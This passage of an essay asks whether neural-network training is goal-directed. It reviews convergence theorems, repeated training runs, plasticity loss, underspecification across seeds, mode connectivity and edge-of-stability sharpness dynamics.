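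This avoids Nagel's problem, because we can still use the term to distinguish a marble from a bacterium even if it applies to both. It doesn't answer another of Bedau's objections, that a faulty system would be directed toward the wrong goal. A thermostat that sticks at 30 degrees would have 30 degrees as its goal. Likewise, training on mislabelled data would have low loss on the wrong labels as its goal, because it is persistent and plastic with respect to that outcome. This seems acceptable for training, since we already have reason to separate a system's goal from its designer's wishes.

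Degrees of goal-directedness are useful for comparing similar systems. The square-root program is more goal-directed with clipping than without it, since it recovers from larger disturbances. GPT-5.1 was more goal-directed, at least with respect to the goal in its prompt, than the other language-model agents that inherited a drifted investment record and drifted further than it did.

Comparing a training run with a trained network is harder, because field theorists have used more than one standard of goal-directedness. A large training run could rank high by Babcock's rule of thumb, since its weights can stray in billions of directions and still return to a low loss. The same run ranks near the marble by the standard McShea and Babcock proposed a year later, which depends on nested fields and entities. McShea also connects goal-directedness with the complexity of the explanation. The trained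 network ranks higher by this standard, because a few equations describe how training changes the weights, while nobody can yet fully explain what determines a large trained network's actions.

Even if field theorists settled on one standard, we would have to compare a distance between settings of the weights with a robot's distance from a door. We could express each distance as a fraction of the largest disturbance that the system can recover from, but then the square-root program without clipping would score as well as a program that can recover from much larger disturbances.

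Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree also cannot settle whether the goal-directed system is the whole training system or the weights, because both views describe the same movements. The same is true of Lee and McShea's scores.

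## Whether training reaches low loss from different starts, under noise and after changes in the data

The case for calling training persistent and plastic has so far relied mostly on programs with one weight. Researchers have also repeatedly trained networks with millions or billions of weights, using different starting weights, noisier batches and altered data. If these runs often failed to reach a low loss, neither the training system nor the weights would show persistence or plasticity.

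Many of the experiments measure performance on new data rather than the training loss. Image experiments usually measure accuracy on test images, and language-model experiments often measure validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Training loss and validation loss are nearly the same when a language model trains on its text only once, because every batch is new. The gap between them can grow when the run repeats its data.

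### What the convergence theorems prove

Gradient descent could stop at a place where the slope is zero but the loss is high. The square-root program has one such place, where the estimate is 0. With many weights, the usual worry is saddle points, where the loss curves upward in some directions and downward in others, as the ground does at a mountain pass.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, showed why gradient descent from a random start almost never ends at a saddle. In one example, the weights are x and y and the loss is ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y². Its lowest points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and it has a saddle at (0, 0). A run that starts with y exactly 0 converges to the saddle. Any other run either reaches one of the lowest points or diverges. The starts that lead to the saddle form a line, and a line has no area, so a random start has zero probability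 of landing on it.

The general theorem covers any smooth loss on which every flat point is either a local minimum or a saddle with at least one direction that curves downward. If the step size is also below a limit that depends on how quickly the slope changes, a run from random weights has probability 1 of ending at a local minimum, unless its weights grow without limit. Later that year, *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the result to losses whose flat points form continuous curves. Networks have many such curves. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, doubling the first weight and halving the second doesn't change the output.

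This is still less than plasticity requires, because a local minimum is only lower than the points around it and may have a high loss. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence can take. In the two-weight example, with a step size of 0.1, a run that starts with y at 0.001 takes nearly 70 steps to reach 0.5, and one that starts with y at 0.000001 takes about 140. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) also notes that convergence with probability 1 need not be fast.

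Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved something about the loss itself. They considered a network with a single layer of m rectified units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. The loss is the squared error on n training examples, no two of which are multiples of each other. If the layer is wide enough and the step size small enough, then with high probability over the random start,

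loss after k steps ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ × initial loss

where η is the step size and λ₀ is a positive number that gets smaller if some of the examples are nearly alike. If ηλ₀/2 were 0.01, for instance, the bound would shrink by 1% at every step and reach a thousandth of the initial loss after about 690 steps.

The guarantee requires a very wide network, with the number of units growing as n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With 1,000 examples, n⁶ is a billion billion. Du and colleagues expected better proofs to reduce this requirement, and *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) extended the result to networks with many layers. But *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026), which takes a different approach for networks of fixed width, notes that all these earlier guarantees need a width at least polynomial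 in the number of examples. Most proofs of fast convergence also rely on strong assumptions about the step size, the starting weights or the loss, according to *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025).

The proof by Du and colleagues also explains why a wide network can succeed from almost any random start. No unit's weights have to move far, and the bound on how far they move halves each time the network's width quadruples. The torpedo is a poor comparison for these networks because it has to find one distant ship, while a very wide network has a solution close to nearly every place it might start. Training is still plastic, since the runs start with a high loss and end with a low one. But it succeeds largely because the target set is spread so widely that a run need not travel far to reach it.

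### Training the same language model many times

Real language models are much narrower than the theorems require, so evidence about them must come from repeated runs. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues added nine training runs to the existing one for each of five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run took 143,000 steps, with about two million word fragments per batch. The runs used the same collection of English documents but differed in their initial weights and in how the documents were shuffled into batches.

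The researchers compared the runs by their accuracy on four sets of multiple-choice and word-prediction questions. Of the 50 runs, 48 stayed within two standard deviations of the average for their model size. The two outliers both trained models with 410 million weights, and they were the only runs in which the researchers saw the training loss jump suddenly. In these two runs, statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, became unusual long before accuracy fell.

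With two failures in ten runs, the true failure rate at that size could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. None of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes was an outlier, so the failure rate there is probably below about 7%. Calling the two runs failures may also overstate the result, because the researchers identified them by comparing them with their neighbours rather than by whether they had learned anything.

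Other experiments compare the loss directly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varies the starting weights and the noise one at a time, with five runs in each condition. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports five runs of a smaller network, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports training a larger one on three separate samples of text.

| Study | Weights | What differed between runs | Standard deviation of loss |
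|---|---|---|---|
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | Initial weights | 0.0076 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | Order of the data | 0.0072 |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million | Both | 0.0082 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million | Both | 0.0027 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion | Sample of training text | 0.0002 to 0.0032 |

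These differences are tiny. A network that assigned equal probability to 50,000 word fragments would have a loss of about 10.8, and the runs in the last row all finished near 3. If two networks' losses differ by 0.008, the one with the lower loss typically gives the correct fragment a probability 0.8% higher than the other.

If the initial weights and the data order contributed independently to the variation between runs, changing both should have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105 in the 300-million-weight network. The measured standard deviation is barely higher than for either change alone. The estimates are rough, with only five runs per condition, but they fit earlier findings that a very small difference between two runs, whatever its source, can produce most of the variation between them.

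Training losses are similarly close. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared runs of a 124-million-weight network that differed only in initial weights or only in data order. The smoothed training losses of two such runs differed by about 0.011 to 0.016, averaged over the whole run. The finished networks can still behave differently. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of 1.3-billion-weight networks on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds, although their loss on encyclopedia text was fairly stable.

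How often runs fail depends heavily on the settings. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports five runs of a 111-million-weight network at each of many settings, and the runs at each setting nearly always agreed closely. The exception was training with a high, constant step size, where the loss sometimes jumped and some runs never fully recovered. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), one of three runs diverged in one configuration of a 1.3-billion-weight network, while the other two converged.

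The loss can also rise during a run without any sudden jump. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) re-examined the public records of the original Pythia runs. The smoothed training loss of the 70-million-weight network reached its lowest value, 2.828, about a third of the way through training. The 160-million-weight network reached its lowest, 2.465, about halfway through. Only the 410-million-weight network was still improving near the end. Van der Wal and colleagues also saw the accuracy of the smaller networks drop, which they connect with earlier work on a mismatch between small internal representations and a large vocabulary. For the smaller networks, "tends toward a low loss" is accurate only if the target set includes losses somewhat above the lowest one the run reached.

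### Starts that are too small or too large

All these runs began with random weights of a sensible size, which engineers choose carefully. To see why, suppose a network multiplies its input by ten weights in turn and is trained with a step size of 0.01. The loss is (product − 1)², so it is lowest when the product of the ten weights is 1.

If every weight starts at 0.5, the product is about 0.001 and the slope is very shallow, so the weights need about 1,600 steps to get near 1. If they start at 0.1, they need more than 600 million steps. If they start at exactly 0, every gradient is zero and they never move. If they start at 2, the product is 1,024, the first step moves each weight to about −10,000, and the run diverges.

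Repeating a run with new seeds doesn't test whether the result depends on how far the initial weights are from zero. Suppose a network has a million weights, each drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. The distance of the whole set from zero will be 20, give or take about 0.014, so ten seeds start in ten different directions but at practically the same distance. The close agreement between runs shows that the direction hardly matters, but it isn't evidence about starts at a distance of 2 or 200.

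### What batch noise does

We can imitate batch noise by adding random errors to the gradient of the one-weight network. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the step size is 0.1, each update includes a random push of about 0.2. On their own, these pushes would typically move the weight more than 6 units away in 1,000 steps. But the slope keeps pulling the weight back, so it ends up hovering around 3 for the rest of the run, typically about a third of a unit away.

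This is persistence under a disturbance that never stops, but the weight never comes to rest. Its average loss is

ησ²/(4(1 − η))

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors in the gradient. Here the loss stays at about 0.11 instead of falling to zero. Doubling the batch halves σ² and therefore halves this remaining loss. Reducing the step size has almost the same effect, which is one reason engineers usually shrink it during a run. *Straight to Zero* argues that for language models it is best to lower it in a straight line all the way to zero.

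Noise also changes the persistence score that Lee and McShea proposed. When the weight is at 0, far from its target of 3, the slope is much stronger than the noise, so nearly every move brings the weight closer and the score is close to 1. When the weight is a third of a unit from the target, only about 63% of moves bring it closer, and the score drops to 0.26. That is within the range they measured for the person searching for a heat source. A low score may therefore mean only that the run is close to its target, so anyone who scores a real training run should report the score at several levels of loss.

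With a fixed amount of data, smaller batches make each step noisier but allow more steps. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) illustrates this trade-off with two versions of a two-variable problem. One takes 10 steps with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, and the other takes 100 steps with a ratio of 0.3. Momentum is necessary in the first but not in the second, where the extra steps make up for the noise. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) found something similar in real networks. Stochastic gradient descent could compete with Adam on language models about the size of GPT-2, given small batches and careful tuning of momentum and clipping.

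Less noise doesn't always give a better result, either. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, the 1.5-billion-weight network was trained repeatedly on the same billion word fragments. Its validation loss was about 3.00 with batches of 32, 2.98 with batches of 64 and 3.04 with batches of 256. The gaps between batch sizes were much larger than the differences between samples of text. But each batch size had its own step size, and the largest batches had fewer passes through the data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Because the text was repeated, the validation loss also reflects how much the network memorized.

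The simple formula doesn't carry over to most language models either, because it describes plain gradient descent. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) warns that the standard theory of gradient noise also assumes plain gradient descent, although engineers usually train language models with Adam. The experiments do support the claim that runs can reach a similar loss under quite different levels of noise, as long as the step size suits the batch.

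### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment on pictures from ten categories, such as cats and trucks, in which the researchers replaced every label with one chosen at random. With the same settings used for the original labels, training fitted the random labels perfectly. On new pictures, the networks did no better than guessing, with an error of 90%.

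Once fitting began, it was quick. Networks also fitted pictures of pure noise and started to converge on them sooner than on real pictures with random labels. The theorem by Du and colleagues predicts this success for very wide networks, because its only assumption about the labels is that they are not too large.

These results have held up. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats them as the source of the puzzle of why networks that can fit anything do well on new data. The results also show that training reaches a low training loss whether or not there is anything to learn. So if the training system has a goal, it is not to recognize cats and trucks, even though the engineers want that and usually get it.

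But each of these runs started with fresh weights, so the experiment tested whether training can reach many different targets, not whether it can recover when the target changes. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks first on random labels and then on new pictures. The earlier training helped in some cases, but in others it did harm because the later layers had become too specialized.

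### Long sequences of tasks

A long series of changes in the data can harm training even if a single change does not. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on thousands of image tasks in succession and found that their ability to learn new tasks declined severely. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) trained a simple network to fit random labels for pictures of handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. The network fitted the early tasks perfectly, but after 50 tasks its accuracy on the training data had fallen to the level of guessing.

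That is a failure to reach a low training loss, not just poor performance on new data. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) criticizes researchers for often using one name for both. Only a failure to reach a low training loss shows that a run has left its basin of attraction with respect to that loss.

A network with one rectified unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is w when w is positive and 0 otherwise, the correct output is 3, and the weight has settled at 3. The data then change so that the correct output is −5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4, then 0.12, then −0.904. The unit now outputs 0, and a small change in the weight would not alter that, so the gradient is zero. When the correct output changes back to 3, the weight stays at −0.904 forever.

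Without the rectifier, the weight would have followed the data to −5 and come back. This agrees with *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), which gives theoretical and experimental evidence that networks without such nonlinear units do not lose trainability, even with many layers. In ordinary networks, though, inactive units are only one of several suspected causes of lost trainability.

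Most of the early evidence came from small networks and artificial tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, instead used ordinary text in eight languages. They trained each network on five billion tokens of English, then Chinese, French and so on, repeating the sequence for up to 48 cycles. After every cycle, they trained a copy of the network on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its validation loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main run never used any Vietnamese.

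All eight networks, from 5 million to 314 million weights, eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while an 83-million-weight network did so only after the seventh. Before declining, the larger networks benefited from training on other languages, the largest by more than 1.5% on this measure. Larger networks begin to decline later, but the delay grows more slowly than the number of weights. The decline also appeared when training mixed the languages from the beginning, so it does not require sudden changes in the data.

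Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer's memory and step size before each new language, so the decline must have come from the weights. This counts against the view that the weights are only a passive record of what the rest of the system does, because the same optimizer, loss and data gave better or worse progress depending on the starting weights. The networks still learned Vietnamese, but more slowly, which is a much milder problem than the digit network's complete failure.

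Researchers have proposed many remedies, but there is no settled one for large language models:

- Continual backpropagation, from the 2023 work on thousands of image tasks, keeps resetting a few selected units to new random weights during training.
- *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) tries to keep each layer from greatly stretching or shrinking the signals that pass through it. It did better than rival methods on three sets of image tasks and revived inactive units, but its test on a transformer was small and preliminary.
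- *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* blends each task gradually into the next, on the grounds that real environments seldom change all at once. This prevented most of the loss on the random digits, though a slight decline remained after task 35.

Gradual change can't be the whole answer for language models if the decline also occurs when the mixture of languages stays the same. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured inactive units, weight growth and faulty attention layers, and found no single cause.

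### Early deficits and warm starts

Some disturbances seem to do lasting damage only if they come early. A kitten that cannot see properly during its first months may never develop normal vision. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported a similar effect in networks first trained on degraded pictures. Their accuracy on new pictures stayed lower even after long training on clear ones, and the damage was greatest when the degraded pictures came during the early phase of rapid learning.

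Later work has weakened the case that this is a failure to recover. Pawlak (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, training the network on degraded pictures for some number of passes and then on clear ones for 160. The step size started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% with every pass, so after 100 passes on degraded pictures it had fallen below 0.005. When Pawlak reset it to 0.1 at the switch to clear pictures, most of the gap in accuracy disappeared.

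The lasting damage was largely due to the step size, and the weights could still recover when the optimizer took large steps. As in the square-root program, the basin depends on the step size, which favours Flint's view. However, some of the gap remained, and Pawlak studied only one network and one set of pictures.

Pawlak also used the experiment to explain why warm starts hurt performance. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) showed that a network trained first on part of the data and then on all of it does worse on new data than one trained on all of it from the start. Pawlak treated the partial data as another early deficit and began with only 1,000 pictures, 2% of the total. This did more harm than starting with any of the degraded pictures, but resetting the step size to 0.1 eliminated the gap.

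The 2019 paper proposed its own remedy, called shrink and perturb. Before the new data arrive, the program multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds random noise. This is close to Flint's test with the debugger, except that the change is deliberate. The loss jumps at first, training brings it down again, and the network then does better on new data than if nobody had disturbed it.

Later comparisons show that the effectiveness of these remedies depends on the network. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), methods that reset some or all of the weights worked well in a large image network but helped little in small ones. Penalties on large weights worked well in the small networks but helped little in the large one. The paper reports better results for its own method, which rescales the weights.

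The effects of early deficits and warm starts are not good evidence against plasticity with respect to training loss, because they concern accuracy on new pictures. A network could show either effect and still fit its training data as well as any other. Both effects also seem to have different causes from loss of trainability. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the effect of early deficits in networks without nonlinear units, where loss of trainability does not occur.

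### How wide the basin is

Training reaches low loss across a wide range of initial weight directions, data orders and labels, but across a much narrower range of initial weight sizes and step sizes. At high step sizes, whether a run recovers can depend on the seed.

Whether training still reaches low loss when the data change during a run depends on how many changes there are. Training can usually adapt to one change, though the network may perform somewhat worse on new examples. After a long series of changes, a small network may be unable to fit its training data at all, while larger language models become somewhat slower at learning a new language. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested no model with more than 314 million weights, and models in everyday use are far larger. The trend in their results suggests that these models would also slow down, but later.

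Most of this evidence comes from restarting training or changing the data. A more direct test of persistence would be to disturb the weights of a large language model partway through training and measure how large a disturbance it can recover from. Pythia would suit this test because its developers saved each run at 154 points and released the saved networks. An experimenter could load one of these networks, add random noise to its weights, continue training and compare the training loss with that of an undisturbed copy. Repeating this with increasing noise would show how much it takes to stop half of the runs from returning to the undisturbed copy's loss within, say, 10,000 steps.

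The experimenter would have to keep the step size constant during each test, since otherwise a late disturbance would seem more harmful merely because the optimizer was taking smaller steps. The experimenter should also vary the direction of the disturbance, because a run that recovers from random noise spread over millions of weights might fail after a much smaller change to a few important ones. Clearing the optimizer's memory in half of the runs and comparing the two halves would show how much of the recovery depends on that memory.

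## Whether the target is low loss or a particular behaviour

The experiment proposed for Pythia would count a disturbed run as recovered once its loss returned to that of the undisturbed copy. Suppose a run recovered in this sense, but the two networks answered many new questions differently. The run would have persisted if its target was a low loss, but not if its target was the behaviour of the undisturbed network.

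Whether a run persists therefore depends on how finely we describe its target set. Rajcic and Søgaard raised the same problem about goals. The loss measures behaviour only on the training data. We can test whether training has a more specific target by repeating a run many times and checking whether the resulting networks also agree on unfamiliar inputs.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

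McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on general text. Fine-tuning means further training on a narrower task, in this case judging whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

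On new sentence pairs of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on 93.1% of answers on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A network that uses this shortcut will infer from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

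These scores are accuracies, so the copies' losses may have differed more than their scores. Even so, if the target of fine-tuning were a grasp of subjects and objects, most copies should have acquired it, but they averaged only 19% on these pairs.

The copies did share some failures. Given a passive sentence such as "the senators were helped by the managers", they almost always inferred that the senators had helped the managers, and no copy got more than 4% of these pairs right. If agreement between runs is the test, misreading passives is a more plausible target of fine-tuning than understanding subjects and objects. The evidence is still weak, because all 100 copies started from the same BERT weights, much as both populations of Aldabra rails came from the same species.

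In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

One of their examples is a model of an epidemic with two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 both when β is 0.3 and D is 10 and when β is 0.7 and D is 2, so early data cannot distinguish the two pairs. Yet the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

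When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the final values of β and D depended on the starting value of D. If we overwrote β halfway through, gradient descent would adjust both numbers until the growth rate fitted again, but it would generally end with a different pair. The procedure is persistent with respect to the growth rate but not the size of the peak, the quantity a health ministry would want to know.

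They found the same pattern in real networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two classifiers typically disagreed on 16% of ordinary pictures and on 51% of pictures of objects in unusual settings.

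D'Amour and colleagues also trained a 340-million-weight version of BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. All 100 networks agreed well with human judges (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but they differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between a network's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a network's accuracy was a poor predictor of this correlation.

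Some variation between seeds comes only from the limited number of test questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned the base version of BERT 1,000 times on another task. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but only about 0.21 points would remain with an unlimited supply of questions. For the large version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of its variation came from real differences between the trained networks. Differences of a point or two therefore need this kind of check, but a range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to result from the limited number of questions.

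### Seeds in newer language models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning a large model many times is expensive. The newer studies mostly compare a few runs.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-word probabilities of two networks trained from different random seeds differed at different stages of training. At first, both networks treated all words as about equally likely, so their probabilities were similar. The probabilities became much more similar as the networks learned, then diverged sharply, and finally grew slowly more similar again. This last stage was faster in larger networks and never occurred in the smaller ones.

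This is the best evidence for a more specific target than low loss. If the trend continues, very large networks trained on the same text may make much the same predictions whatever their seed. But the networks' predictions matched sooner and more reliably for common words and grammatical words like "the" than for rare words and those that carry most of a sentence's meaning.

Other results show that differences between runs remain at the end of training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, seeds hardly affected the final loss, but averaging the predictions of several networks still produced a lower loss than using a single network. Averaging can't help if the networks all give the same probabilities. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs had average scores of 54.0% to 54.5% across a set of tasks but differed by 1.6 points on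 a test of grammar. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites work in which researchers found lasting fingerprints of the training seed in language models.

Two models with the same score can also disagree on many individual questions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two fine-tuned models both score 60% but only 20% of their predictions overlap. This must be close to the lowest possible overlap, because two models that each answer 60% of the questions correctly must both be right on at least 20% of them.

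Some features do appear in every run. One is the induction head, a part of a transformer that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in the text and "Mrs" appears again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dalloway" next. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared three seeds at each of six combinations of batch size and text length. With the smallest batches and shortest texts, induction heads emerged after about 20,000 updates, and the standard deviation between seeds was about 15%. In one of the other combinations, it was about 2%.

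Induction heads are thus a better candidate for a target than any answer to an unusual sentence. But continuing repeated patterns helps predict ordinary text, so low loss probably requires something like it. When a behaviour is necessary for low loss, repeating the training run can't show which of the two is the target. We would need to train on data where the behaviour no longer lowers the loss, such as text without any repeated pairs of words. If the target is low loss, induction heads should not form in that run.

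### When the outcome becomes fixed

Even if runs with different seeds reach different solutions, each run may at some point become committed to one of them. For example, suppose we start the square-root program's estimate very near 0 and add a little noise to every step. The noise then determines whether the program ends at √2 or −√2. Once the estimate has reached 1, the same noise is very unlikely to carry it back over the hump at 0.

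We could discover this without knowing the shape of the loss. If we copy the program at the start and run the copies with different noise, they may end at different roots. The line between the roots passes through 0, where the loss is 4. If we instead copy the program when its estimate is 1, both copies almost certainly end near √2, and the loss stays low between them.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, applied this test to image classifiers. They trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then built 30 networks along the straight line between the two copies' weights. At the halfway point, every weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two copies.

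Frankle and colleagues measured the error rate along this line rather than the loss. They subtracted the average error rate of the two copies from the highest error rate on the line. If the difference was below two percentage points, they counted the copies as linearly connected, meaning that no substantial barrier lay between them.

When Frankle and colleagues made the copies before any training, only their smallest network passed. In the others, the error rate between the copies rose to the level of guessing. Copies made later did pass, starting at 1.5% and 3% of the way through training for two networks trained on small pictures, and at 16% and 20% for two trained on a large collection of photographs. Later copies also had less time left to drift apart, so they repeated the test on the small pictures with full-length training after the copying, and the results hardly changed.

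The figures for the photographs depend on measuring errors on test pictures. When errors were measured on the training pictures instead, one of the two networks reached the same stage later, and the other didn't reach it in any of the tests. Since the target here is a low training loss, the commitment may come later than the headline percentages suggest.

After that stage, a run is persistent in a stronger sense, because the weights still reach the same connected region of good solutions despite batch noise. We could describe the rest of the run as directed either at that region or at low loss in general.

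Low loss meets the plasticity criterion better than any one region of weights does, because training can reach low loss from many random starts but can reach a given region only from some of them. Early in training, even two runs with identical starting weights can go to different regions. A particular region therefore meets the persistence criterion for most of the run but does badly on plasticity. If the target must meet both criteria, it is better described as low loss, with the early part of the run determining where the weights reach it.

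A barrier also does not always mean a difference in behaviour. Two networks that differ only by swapped units behave identically, but a network with the average of their weights usually performs worse than either. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) reports a proof that networks that cannot be linearly connected work by different mechanisms, but this can be true only if we first allow for swapped units.

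For the fine-tuned copies of BERT, barriers do seem to match differences in behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study that grouped McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies by whether barriers lay between them. Sorting the copies by whether they used the word-overlap shortcut gave essentially the same groups. Every copy began with the same BERT weights, so BERT's original training had not committed them to either group. A run's commitment to a region under one loss does not necessarily carry over when the loss changes.

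### How the step size limits sharpness

Gradient descent also cannot settle just anywhere that the loss is low. Suppose the loss is ½Sx², where x is a single weight and S is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is Sx, so with step size η the update is

new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

The weight approaches 0 only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive curvature means S must be below 2/η. If S is larger, every step overshoots by more than the last, as happened in the one-weight network with a step size of 1.1. That network's loss, (w − 3)², has a curvature of 2, so its step size must be below 1.

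With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The sharpness of the loss at a point is the largest curvature there in any direction. We can approximate the loss near any setting of the weights by a bowl with the same curvatures, so gradient descent should become unstable wherever the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured sharpness while they trained networks on all the data at every step. Sharpness tended to rise during training. With an ordinary step size η, it rose to 2/η and then stayed there or slightly above, so a step size of 0.01 held it near 200. Meanwhile the loss rose and fell from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. They call this condition the edge of stability. In one network trained with steps so tiny that the 2/η limit played no part,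 sharpness went from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

In another run, they trained with a limit of 200 until the sharpness reached it, then reduced the step size η so that the limit rose to 300. The sharpness immediately began to climb and stopped at about 300. Momentum also changes the limit, which becomes 3.8/η for one standard kind of momentum with the common coefficient of 0.9. In their experiments with momentum, the sharpness rose to the limit for each setting and levelled off.

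### Why the weights don't diverge

On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent diverges when the curvature is too high for the step size. In a network, the curvature can change during training, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022) showed in *Self-Stabilization* that the overshooting itself reduces the curvature.

We can see how this happens in a loss with two weights, ½sx², where x is the distance from the floor of a valley and s sets how steep its sides are. With a step size of 0.1, the limit on s is 20. If s starts at 21 and x at 0.1, each step carries x across the valley and about a tenth further from the floor. But s is also a weight, and the slope of the loss with respect to s is ½x², so each step lowers s by 0.05x², which is only 0.0005 at first. After 35 steps, x has grown to about 1.5, each step lowers s by about 0.11, and s has just fallen below 20. The swings then shrink, and s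 settles near 18.9.

In a neural network, the pursuit of a lower loss usually pushes the sharpness up again, so the cycle repeats. Damian and colleagues describe it approximately with two equations:

new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here x is the size of the swing, y is the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, α is the rate at which following the slope of the loss raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the swings lower it. When y is positive, the swings grow. Once they are larger than √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall, and when y becomes negative, the swings shrink. This is negative feedback of the kind that Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought goal-directed behaviour depends on.

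In a real network several directions often reach the limit together, and their swings interact chaotically. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stopped trying to follow each swing and calculated the average path instead. They call this smooth path the central flow. When only one direction is at the limit, it is

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

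where ∇L is the slope of the loss, ∇S is the slope of the sharpness and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Without the second term, the weights would simply slide down the loss. The second term pushes them toward lower sharpness. Only one value of σ² holds the sharpness exactly at 2/η, and Cohen and colleagues found that this value matched the swings they measured.

The central flow also explains why the loss is jumpy. The weights keep bouncing up the sides of the valley, so the observed loss is, on average, the loss on the smooth path plus about σ²/η. The loss on the smooth path never rises. The derivation is informal, but the path stayed close to real training runs in several kinds of network. It was less accurate with very large step sizes and after sudden spikes in the loss.

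### Whether sharpness is a second goal

By the persistence and plasticity criteria, holding the sharpness at 2/η, where η is the step size, looks like a goal. If the sharpness goes too high, training brings it back down, and networks of different kinds reach the same value from different starting points. Nobody put this value into the loss, and engineers usually choose a step size to make training fast and reliable, not to set the sharpness. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) calls 2/η the "target" sharpness.

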